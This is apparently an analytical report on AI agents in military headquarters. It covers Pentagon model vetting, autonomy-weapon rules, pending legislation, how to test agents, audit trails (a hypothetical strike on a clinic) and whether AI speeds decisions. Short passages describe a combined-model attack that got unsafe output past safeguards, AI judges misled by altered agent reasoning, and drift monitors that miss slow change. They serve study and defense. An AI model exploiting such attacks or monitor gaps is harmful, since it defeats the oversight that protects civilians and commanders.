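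The department's own 180-day deadline passed on September 2. Vincent reported that the department expected to finish by October, so it seems to have missed the deadline by weeks. Even so, Maven changed models in far less time than the 18 months the department had spent vetting Anthropic. Google and OpenAI already had Pentagon contracts, which must have helped. Officials may also have hurried the security checks, or found that parts of the old process had been spent waiting.

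Having several models ready protects a headquarters against losing one, but the staff then has to test its agents on each. The headquarters also remains dependent on the contractor's software, which is a larger problem. Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared being locked into a single contractor's AI software, which the department was using in its experiments. Proprietary interfaces add to that risk. If the Pentagon ever fell out with Palantir, Maven's users could lose their data connections, screens and workflows as well as a model.

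### Which brakes protect

A delay protects people only if someone uses it to look for a reason to stop. The Army's reviewers used one this way when they found that their new system kept no log. When a file waits for weeks because no office has the authority to move it, the delay does not make it any safer. Limits on what an agent can open or send are the most valuable of these constraints because they work even when nobody is checking.

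Security reviews are a less clear case, because they can also make a network less safe. If every repair needs a new approval, known flaws stay open while the approval is pending, and Stanton no longer wants anyone to postpone patches. The case for faster approval is strong for patches but weaker for an agent's first permission to send orders, because a mistake in that decision would affect everything the agent did afterward.

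A headquarters could therefore approve repairs and read-only tools quickly and require a full review only when an agent gains the power to change or send something. It would need to draw that line carefully, because even a read-only tool can cause problems. The app that screens cables at Transportation Command, for example, can still hide an important one.

As a side effect, poor connections have also limited how much a staff has to review. XVIII Airborne Corps officials told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation and might reach 5,000 a day with more advanced AI. If each target took ten minutes to review, the corps would need more than 100 officers for the work instead of two, and it would need them in place before it improved the connections.

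## Whether testing and audit trails hold up

An authorization to operate covers a program's security but not the quality of its military advice. A separate Pentagon rule covers testing and human judgment for weapons, but it may not apply to software that helps a headquarters choose targets.

### A rule for weapons and a law for planners

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires realistic testing, compliance with the law of war, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who points out that such judgment does not require manual control. A person can assess the situation, decide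 to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defense authorization act, the department must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

The directive's stated purpose does not mention software that drafts a campaign plan or ranks targets for a person to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that runs a kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition, which suggests the present one excludes it. Maven's fire orders are harder to classify, because software that sends an order straight to an artillery unit's computer is arguably part of the weapon.

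The directive may have changed since. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told Hegseth to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption and controllable systems as joint aims. Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people already confuse "agentic warfare" with autonomous weapons.

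The law of war covers headquarters more clearly. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or protected. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The duty falls on people, whatever software they use. Better software may make the duty stricter, because checking 1,000 files against new satellite images is arguably feasible once a program can do it overnight.

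### What Congress wants to add

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. Maven has far more users than that, but a planning agent that 40 officers use would not qualify unless the department treats the whole platform it runs on as the system. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The deadlines are also late for software whose models change several times a year.

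Two drafts of the 2027 act go further. The House version would require rules for AI "used for operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Weaponeering means matching weapons to targets. This wording would explicitly cover campaign planning software, at least where it influences the use of force, but it might not cover an agent that allocates fuel. The House Armed Services Committee also included a program for reporting AI incidents.

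The Senate version is more specific about records. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this version would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt. It could have to do this additional testing with far less money, because the administration had asked to cut its budget by two-thirds.

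A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand classifies support for lethal targeting as a high-consequence decision. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), the bill would require a designated person with documented authority and the practical ability to override the system. Practical ability is the harder requirement to meet, because an officer with eight seconds per target can hardly use that authority.

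None of this appears to be binding yet. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests the act had not become law.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Rules that require testing help only if the tests reveal how a system will behave in service. Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into three parts: a claim about what must be true of the system, the evidence testers observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

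Suppose a headquarters claims that its logistics agent will propose stranding a unit without fuel in fewer than 1 run in 100. Testers run the agent 300 times on exercise data and never see such a proposal. If the true rate were 1%, a clean record would be unlikely:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The claim is precise and the evidence is good, but the argument is weak because it assumes that the agent will behave in service as it did in the test. By the third week of a war, the agent may have stored hundreds of notes, gained access to an ally's database and received requests that nobody thought of during the exercise. It would then be a somewhat different system from the one tested in the 300 runs. The headquarters could satisfy every procedural requirement and still have little reason to expect the same result.

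To see how general the problem is, Richard and colleagues identified what each of their 240 documented test practices assumes about the system under test. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be specified? | One test can stand for a class of similar cases | It invents sequences of actions, so cases that look alike can have very different consequences |
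| | They know what kinds of information it will receive | It chooses its own sources as it works |
| | Its connections to tools and databases are fixed | It can gain tools and other agents after the test |
| Is it stable? | Repeated runs are independent samples of one process | Each step feeds the next, and stored notes carry over between runs |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behavior without a new software version |
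| | Its objective stays the same | It splits goals into smaller ones and changes their order |
| Do its parts combine predictably? | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Agents send each other free text that no tester wrote |
| Can it be supervised? | An operator understands it and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | It adapts, works quickly and delegates to other agents |

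An agent that chooses its own inputs is hard to test. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the picture of the sea around a naval task group and decides which radars, aircraft and sonars to query. If testers jam half the radars, the agent turns to other sources. Both the conditions and the information the agent works from have then changed, so the testers can't easily tell which change made the picture worse. The agent also fills only the gaps it finds, so a picture that looks complete may still have gaps it missed.

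In a second scenario, two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. To judge the agent rather than a single plan, a tester has to run it many times and measure how much the plans vary in content and in how long they take to produce.

In a third example, an agent that coordinates several levels of command changes their priorities. It may have read a new intelligence report or misunderstood what the commander wants. The orders look the same, and subordinate headquarters rearrange their work either way.

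Combining models adds its own risks. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on two models that complied with fewer than 3% of attacks when targeted separately. An attacker who used them together got unsafe output 43% of the time. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a headquarters, but the experiment shows that testing each agent separately is not enough.

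Human staffs would fail several of these tests too. Two staffs write different plans for the same problem, officers carry memories from week to week, and nobody certifies a planning section with 300 identical runs. Armed forces rely instead on training, exercises and having several people check the work. Agents can go through exercises as well, so the standard that Richard and colleagues apply may be stricter than the one armies apply to themselves. However, officers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while many headquarters may use agents built on the same one or two models, which could all make the same mistake at the same time.

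### What tests can still support

Richard and colleagues derive ten claims that testers might try to support, and they think several narrow ones are within reach if the methods mature. One is that an agent works within a declared mission, such as planning truck movements between named ports from named databases. This follows the example of self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, weather and speeds the cars can handle. The boundaries are harder to declare in war because an enemy will try to push the agent outside them.

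A tester who grades only an agent's final recommendation will miss errors in how the agent reached it. For example, an agent might read the tide table for the wrong port and still recommend the right one by luck. Checking every step by hand is slow, so researchers use other AI models as judges. In the first benchmark to compare these judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task, and rewording the grading instructions could change the verdict. Such judges are therefore suitable for finding runs that a person should examine, but not for certifying a system.

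Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary between runs that start with the same memory. This would show a planning staff whether the plan they received is typical or one of many quite different plans the agent might have produced.

The most useful claim for a headquarters is probably that ordinary software blocks any action that breaks a written rule. For example, a rule might forbid moving the unit screening the main attack unless the commander personally approves. A tester can check that the software blocks such an order without knowing why the model proposed it. But the rule has to be precise, and nobody has found a way to write "respect the commander's intent" that precisely.

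Because test results go out of date, Richard and colleagues propose that each approval to use an agent have an expiry date and an owner. One way to check whether an agent has changed is to keep a frozen copy from when it passed its tests and give the copy a sample of the live requests. If the copy and the working agent disagreed on 2 of 50 requests in the first week and 15 of 50 in the tenth, the staff would have a reason to investigate before anything went wrong. The copy has to stay fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior can miss a slow change.

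These claims could justify letting an agent book trucks, but they would not show that its advice on a campaign is sound. Many of the methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under real headquarters conditions.

Richard and colleagues also do not assess whether people can supervise agents. That would take experiments on people, which their collection of test practices does not include. It would also take a baseline for the agent's performance, because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often it is right. This limit is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves out human supervision, the safeguard that officials mention most. Richard and colleagues conclude that until criteria for supervision exist, promises of oversight like the Pentagon's for Agent Network are based on an operator's presence, not on evidence that the operator exercises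 control.

### What an audit trail has to hold

If an agent changes priorities, the orders alone cannot show whether it responded to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander. A record of what the agent read just before the change might show which happened.

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the version of every record the agent used, because the database entry may have changed since. The audit trail also has to identify the model version and keep the prompts, including the officer's request, the standing instructions and any notes the agent loaded from memory. Tool calls, with their inputs and results, show what the agent looked up and what it never checked. The trail should also include the options the agent discarded, since one of them may have been better than any plan the commander saw. It should record who approved the result, what was on that person's screen and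 how long it was open.

Software has to record the source and time of each piece of information when it arrives, because nobody can reliably add them later. Richard and colleagues report that builders seldom do this for an agent's memory. Even a full trace shows only which notes the agent used before it changed its behavior, not which of them caused the change. Testers can look for the cause by altering one note and running the agent again with everything else the same.

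A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for a record of its actions, because the reasoning may not match what led to them. In 2026 research cited by Richard and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues altered agents' written reasoning but left their actions unchanged, which raised the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90%. An investigator should treat the reasoning as a claim to check against the tool calls.

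### A clinic on the target list

A hypothetical case shows how useful each kind of record is. At 06:00 an agent copies a list of 120 targets and compares it with the no-strike list, the register of places that forces must not attack. Target 87, a warehouse, passes. At 09:10 an aid organization reports that it has moved a clinic into the warehouse, and an officer adds the building to the no-strike list. Other agents keep using the 06:00 copy of the target list to choose weapons and rank the targets. At 14:20 a major approves 30 targets in four minutes, an average of eight seconds each. Aircraft bomb the warehouse at 17:00.

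| Record | What an investigator would learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The major approved target 87 in a batch of 30 | Whether the major had any sign of a problem |
| Screen | The major saw "no-strike check passed", with no time beside it | When the check took place |
| Tool calls | The agent checked the no-strike list at 06:00 and never again | Whether the list changed later |
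| Data versions | The clinic entry arrived more than five hours before the approval | Where else the old copy went |
| Links between copies | The weapon choices, the ranking and a list sent to an ally all came from the 06:00 copy | Why nobody required a second check |
| Prompts and settings | The standing instructions asked for only one check | Whether a second check would have removed the target |
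| Written reasoning | The agent wrote that target 87 was not on the no-strike list, which was true at 06:00 | That the statement had gone out of date |

The version history matters most for deciding who was at fault. If the no-strike database kept only its current entries, the investigator would find a clinic on the list, an approval and a strike, and it would look as though the major or the agent had ignored the entry. The history shows that the fault lies mainly with whoever designed a workflow with only one early check. It also bears on the legal duty to cancel an attack, which depends on what people knew and when. The officer who added the clinic knew at 09:10, and the major apparently never did.

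The investigator could also replay the morning by feeding the agent the recorded answers to its queries. If the replay reproduced the error, the investigator could add a second check at 14:00, with the clinic on the list, and see whether the agent dropped the target. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay covers only the exchanges the software recorded. It could not show whether the major would have noticed a warning.

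Better records would not have saved the clinic. Once several agents have used a fact, corrections often fail to reach every copy of it, and the programs researchers propose for finding those copies take time. A simpler safeguard would have ordinary software check each target against the live no-strike list immediately before an order leaves, and block the order if the target is listed. Testers could add 100 late entries to the list during an exercise and count how many orders against them the software blocked. The safeguard would still fail if the aid organization's message never reached the list, or if the list were on a network the software could not read.

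### Investigations and paper records

The investigation of the strike on the school in Minab was an obvious occasion to use audit trails. The Pentagon has withheld the full findings, so outsiders don't know whether investigators examined Maven's logs. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from interviews. Neither case provides a public example of an investigator reconstructing a decision from an agent's log.

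Minab shows that a stored record can help afterward. The analyst's 2019 remark later established that someone had noticed the school. But that was an ordinary note by a person, and an agent's log would be much longer, so somebody would have to know where to look in it.

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that staffs working by telephone, chat and spreadsheet keep poor records too. If a human staff had made the same mistake with the warehouse, the investigator might find two files with the same name, no record of the call from the aid organization, and three officers who remembered the morning differently, with no way to rerun it. A well-kept agent log would be a clear improvement for establishing what happened and when.

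An audit trail would help less with the reasons for a decision. An investigator can ask a planner why she did not check the list again, compare her answer with her colleagues' and hold her responsible for it. Her answer may be self-serving, but she was there and made the choice. An agent asked the same question a month later would write a new explanation, perhaps with a different model and a changed memory.

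The reply also depends on the headquarters keeping a good log. The early version of the Army's new command system did not record what its users did, so someone investigating a mistaken strike might have learned more from the two spreadsheets than from the system.

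## Whether headquarters decide faster

Headquarters buy planning software largely to save time, but safeguards such as a last check of the no-strike list take time. How much time they save overall depends on the whole decision cycle, which runs from a change in the situation until forces act on a decision about it and includes more than drafting a plan.

John Boyd, an American Air Force colonel, described the cycle as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Suppose a drone crew sees that a bridge is down. The staff works out which convoys were due to cross it, the commander chooses another route, and the convoys turn around. Their reports from the new road begin the next loop. In Boyd's view, commanders succeed by completing the loop faster than the enemy, who is then always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

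*The Command or Control Dilemma* (Roman, 1997) divided the loop into gathering information (the first two steps) and making decisions (the last two). Roman, an Air Force intelligence officer, thought technology had sped up the gathering but that deciding had hardly become faster since Alexander the Great's time. If so, AI agents could do more to speed up headquarters than the telegraph or radio did, because agents also draft and compare options.

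### Speeding up one step

If software does a share p of the work s times faster, the new total time, as a fraction of the old, is:

(1 − p) + p/s

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Take the earlier case in which mission analysis fills a quarter of planning time and software cuts it by the 36% that Scale AI advertises, which means doing it about 1.56 times faster (1 ÷ 0.64):

0.75 + 0.25/1.56 ≈ 0.91

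The whole process becomes 9% shorter. Even if the software did mission analysis instantly, the saving would be only 25%.

The formula can also test large claims, such as Cameron Stanley's testimony that synchronizing targeting in the Middle East went from taking weeks to taking hours. If the time fell from two weeks to ten hours, only 3% of it would remain, so the software would have had to speed up steps that took at least 97% of the original time. That is possible if staffs had spent most of the two weeks waiting for messages and meetings. Alternatively, the new estimate may leave out stages that the old one included.

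The formula assumes that steps follow one another. When two steps happen at the same time, speeding up the shorter one saves no time overall. If a staff writes its plan while divers spend two days surveying a harbor, finishing the plan in an hour instead of a day still leaves the staff waiting for the divers.

### When proposals wait for a signature

Faster drafting can also lengthen the wait for approval. Suppose one colonel approves all proposals and needs six minutes for each on average, so the colonel can handle ten an hour. Proposals arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, which treats both the arrivals and the review times as random, the average time from arrival to approval, in hours, is:

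1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − proposals arriving per hour)

| Proposals per hour | Share of the colonel's time in use | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 12 | More than 100% | Keeps growing |

Increasing the number of proposals from 5 to 8 an hour adds 18 minutes to the wait for a decision, but increasing it from 9 to 9.5 adds an hour. A colonel who is almost fully booked has little time to catch up after a hard case, so the proposals behind it are delayed.

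Now suppose the staff takes an hour to draft each proposal and sends the colonel five an hour. An average proposal takes 72 minutes from the start of drafting to approval. Software then cuts drafting to ten minutes, and the staff sends 9.5 proposals an hour. The average time to approval rises to 130 minutes. The headquarters approves nearly twice as many proposals, which may be worth the delay, but an aircrew that needs one particular answer waits longer for it.

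If the staff dropped its weakest ideas and sent only eight proposals an hour, the average would fall to 40 minutes. Adding a second colonel with the same authority would cut it to about 18 minutes, even at 9.5 proposals an hour. A single colonel who spent three minutes on each proposal instead of six would cut it to about 16 minutes. A headquarters that measures only speed would therefore prefer hurrying one colonel to adding a second.

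Real headquarters handle urgent proposals first, which shortens their wait but makes routine ones wait longer. The model therefore shows how delay grows but does not predict how long any particular staff would wait.

### Where the delay may move

Lawyers review an American target before a commander approves it, as Albergotti described in his account of the school strike in Iran. If software doubles the number of nominated targets and the legal office stays the same size, a backlog may form there. A backlog is also likely where headquarters share orders with allies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could apply the release rules and produce one version that every partner may read. But someone with authority still has to release it, and officials told GAO that gaps in such authority cause some of their longest delays.

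The commander's attention is harder to expand. *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* (Storr, 2015) describes a proposal for a community project in Baghdad. The corps headquarters in Iraq needed six days just to organize the briefings for a brigadier general to sign it. On the fifth day someone noticed that a militia was already doing the same thing, and the staff dropped the plan. An agent might have written the slides in a minute and even spotted the militia's project, but it could not have made the general available sooner.

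Other limits are physical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery runs out of ammunition faster when it finds targets faster. An air operations center can refuel only as many aircraft as its tankers allow. In September 2026 Stanley said that preparing supplies for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days was now a bigger challenge than the tactical use of AI. Harper reports that he also said the department had underestimated how long wars would last, and asked whether its supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years. If they can't, planning strikes faster will mostly make supplies run short sooner.

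The next target list depends partly on whether the last strike worked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect agents to speed up the processing of mission reports and damage assessments. But an agent can't assess an image before a satellite or drone has taken it, and smoke or cloud may hide the damage for a day.

Subordinate units also need time to prepare. If a squadron needs eight hours to plan its missions, brief crews and load weapons, but the air operations center changes its order every six hours, the squadron never finishes. The center would still look very fast if measured only by how quickly it issues orders.

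### Telegraph, radio and video

People have predicted instant decisions before. Roman reproduces a table by General Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, in which deciding takes months in the Revolutionary War, weeks in the Civil War, days in World War II and hours in the Gulf War. The entry for the "war of tomorrow" is "immediate". These are rough impressions, and they seem to describe the quickest decisions. In the Gulf War, the air tasking order took 72 hours, and General Merrill McPeak complained, "We have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon." The official timeline has not shortened since. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in the Air Force's 2024 manual it begins 108 hours before execution.

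The telegraph sped up decisions. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) describes how the American president could follow the Civil War from the War Department's telegraph office and how commanders could redirect reinforcements quickly. The telegraph also gave generals in the field less independence. Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes how generals in England used it to send daily plans to the front during the Crimean War. The Prussian commander Helmuth von Moltke valued the telegraph but pitied any general with "a telegraph wire attached to his back". The historian Robert Citino writes that a mobile offensive was nearly impossible to control by telegraph because the wires were fixed in place.

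Commanders no longer needed a wire to communicate once they had radio, but distant leaders were still tempted to direct operations themselves. The US military had one radio for every 38.6 soldiers in World War II and one for every 4.5 in Vietnam. During the 1975 attempt to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a captured American cargo ship, the commander on the scene got so many orders from Washington that he turned his radios off.

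Live drone video let senior officers watch as well as talk. Singer describes a four-star general who spent two hours studying one compound, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. The general thought this was time well spent because he would answer for any mistake. Singer asks who was doing the general's own job in the meantime. Another officer told Singer about information that could have saved lives but "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

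Better pictures did not always improve understanding either. In Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because they had planned for Americans to be there. In Boyd's terms, they oriented wrongly even though they could observe the fighters almost instantly.

The historian Martin van Creveld offers an explanation for this pattern. According to Roman's summary, he argues that central control reduces uncertainty at the top and increases it at the bottom. Commanders want less uncertainty for themselves, so they use new technology to pull information and decisions upward. According to a summary of his book *Command in War* at the bookseller Powell's, armies have advanced less through new technology than by finding ways around the limits of the technology they had.

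Western navies also tended to centralize at first when they got better communications, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. But in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s, the commander at sea and his superiors in Florida and Washington all saw the same picture, and the regional commander found that Washington felt less need to interfere. Defense News' *30 years tactical networks democratized decision making* (2016) reports that newer networks pushed decisions down to small units. In Roman's best example of speed, German units in World War II often counterattacked within 30 minutes of losing a position, while their opponents usually took hours. The Germans had no new device for this, but their officers could act without asking permission.

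This history suggests that technology can support either arrangement, and that who is allowed to decide matters at least as much as how fast information moves. Agents might encourage generals to make more decisions themselves, because they spare a general the two hours of watching and offer a list of possible orders. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* reports that experts warn against using AI to micromanage from headquarters and favor using it to support initiative at lower levels.

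### Why staffs grew

Storr, who has observed command posts for years, found that many had more than doubled in size since about 2003 and took longer to write worse plans. Computers should have allowed headquarters to shrink, but word processors made long orders easy to write and email made them easy to send, so staffs pasted in text from the headquarters above instead of summarizing it. By comparison, the order that began the Normandy landings in 1944 was about a dozen pages long.

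In Afghanistan, Storr saw a planning chief work up to 16 hours a day and issue as many as ten short orders a day. Only about one in 15 changed the task of even a single infantry section. At that rate, the headquarters made a difference on the ground about twice every three days. An agent could have written the orders much faster, but issuing more of them would have given the units more to read.

Adding people to a staff also adds coordination work. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to coordinate, so 20 people form 190 pairs and 200 people form 19,900. No staff uses every pair, but a staff ten times as large can need far more than ten times the coordination.

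Storr's account is one experienced observer's view and includes no measured planning times. He doesn't blame computers alone. He also points to coalitions, which gave more countries a claim to posts, and to headquarters growing because they no longer had to move. Defence in Depth's *The Twenty-First Century General* (2018) offers a more favourable explanation, that the scope of operations has widened until one commander can no longer make all the decisions. The complaint also predates computers. After the Civil War, General William Sherman wrote that "a bulky staff implies a division of responsibility, slowness of action, and indecision" (quoted in Tactical Notebook's *Sherman on staffs*).

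### The case for smaller staffs

Benjamin Jensen, a strategy scholar at CSIS and an Army reserve officer, believes agents can finally reverse the growth of headquarters staffs. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, he and Strohmeyer expect small staffs with agents to cut decision times from days to minutes. Their team examined three staff designs against three ways China might attack Taiwan: a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion. In the best design, which they call the Adaptive Staff Model, the plan is never final, because agents keep revising the options as information arrives and people keep correcting the agents.

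Jensen's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025) reports that the team tested this design with several AI models and that it did best with each. Such a test helps in choosing a design, but a working headquarters also has lawyers, allies and a commander who is not always available. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Matthew Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. Two Scale AI executives who argue for new staff structures in War on the Rocks likewise disclose a commercial interest.

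Jensen's argument about survival is stronger than his argument about speed. Russia lost so many headquarters in Ukraine that people speak of a "graveyard of command posts", and smaller posts are harder to find. Storr's observations support this part of the case. He found that naval headquarters, which had to stay small, were typically more effective.

Others want to remove people from the decision cycle as well as from the headquarters building. Scale AI describes people "in the loop" as a bottleneck and wants commanders "on the loop", overseeing agents instead of approving each action, which moves toward level 5 of the delegation scale. It compares decision advantage to playing chess with three moves for each of the opponent's. But a headquarters can't make moves faster than its forces can carry them out, and a convoy may need two days to move. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes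 further and predicts that any military that keeps humans in or even on the loop will lose. That forecast depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task, and it fits an opening exchange of missiles better than a campaign lasting months.

Scale AI's historical model is Britain's air defense network of 1940, in which people in a central room combined radar reports and headquarters sent fighters to meet the bombers. That headquarters decided fast, and *Book review information technology and military power* reports Jon Lindsay's explanation that the problem was clear and the organization matched it closely. Campaign planners seldom have such a clear problem.

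The strongest evidence against reorganizing staffs now comes from the Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 wargame in which a team asked Scale AI's Donovan software for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realized this after thirty minutes of play, and even then one member objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This was one team using GPT-4o, a model far weaker than today's, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but players who are used to good plans may take longer to notice a bad one.

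Much of this dispute depends on what happens to the officers who no longer draft plans. If a headquarters shrinks from 200 people to 40, the number of possible pairs of staff falls from 19,900 to 780, and the saving in coordination could exceed anything gained from faster writing. But the people who draft plans also check them. A headquarters that removes them because software now writes the drafts will get drafts sooner but take longer to check them. It will also have fewer people to take over when the network fails, which Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves want staffs to be able to do.

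Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favor the software, warn that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides, who validates the results and how people oversee them. The German counterattacks and the waiting colonel support this. European Command has already built agents into its decision process, but an account in War on the Rocks says this is no "magic fix" and takes a lot of staff work.

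### Spending the time that software saves

A staff that works faster can use the time it saves to think through its plan instead of issuing the order sooner. Jensen expects officers to use the time they now spend on slides to ask what could go wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say an ammunition staff could either react faster or examine more alternatives, depending on the situation.

When something other than staff work sets the deadline, staff would naturally spend the time they save on review. If a ship can't sail until Thursday's tide, staff who finish the plan on Tuesday have two days to check it. A headquarters can also use the time to decide later. An air operations center that needed fewer hours for scheduling could close its target list 20 hours before flying instead of 36. The commander could then choose targets using information up to 16 hours more recent, without delaying takeoff.

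Tempo matters more when the opportunity is about to disappear, as with a missile launcher that will move within the hour. Even then, review can sometimes save time. Suppose one plan in five has a flaw that costs 30 hours to repair once units have started to move, and a four-hour review catches 80% of these flaws while they are still easy to fix. The average saving per plan is:

0.2 × 0.8 × 30 hours = 4.8 hours

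The review takes four hours and saves more time than that, so it is worth doing even without counting lives or fuel. If the flaw appeared in only one plan in ten, the review would save an average of 2.4 hours, less than it takes, and the case for it would depend on how much harm the flaw could do.

A staff under pressure will probably use the time AI saves to move faster, unless someone decides otherwise beforehand. Hegseth's strategy requires the Pentagon to track how long operations take with its AI projects, but when a check prevents a mistake, there is little to report. In the war with Iran, the United States had weeks to prepare, and senior commanders still reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A commander who wants the saved hours used for review could schedule that review in the planning timetable before the software arrives and make a named officer responsible for it.
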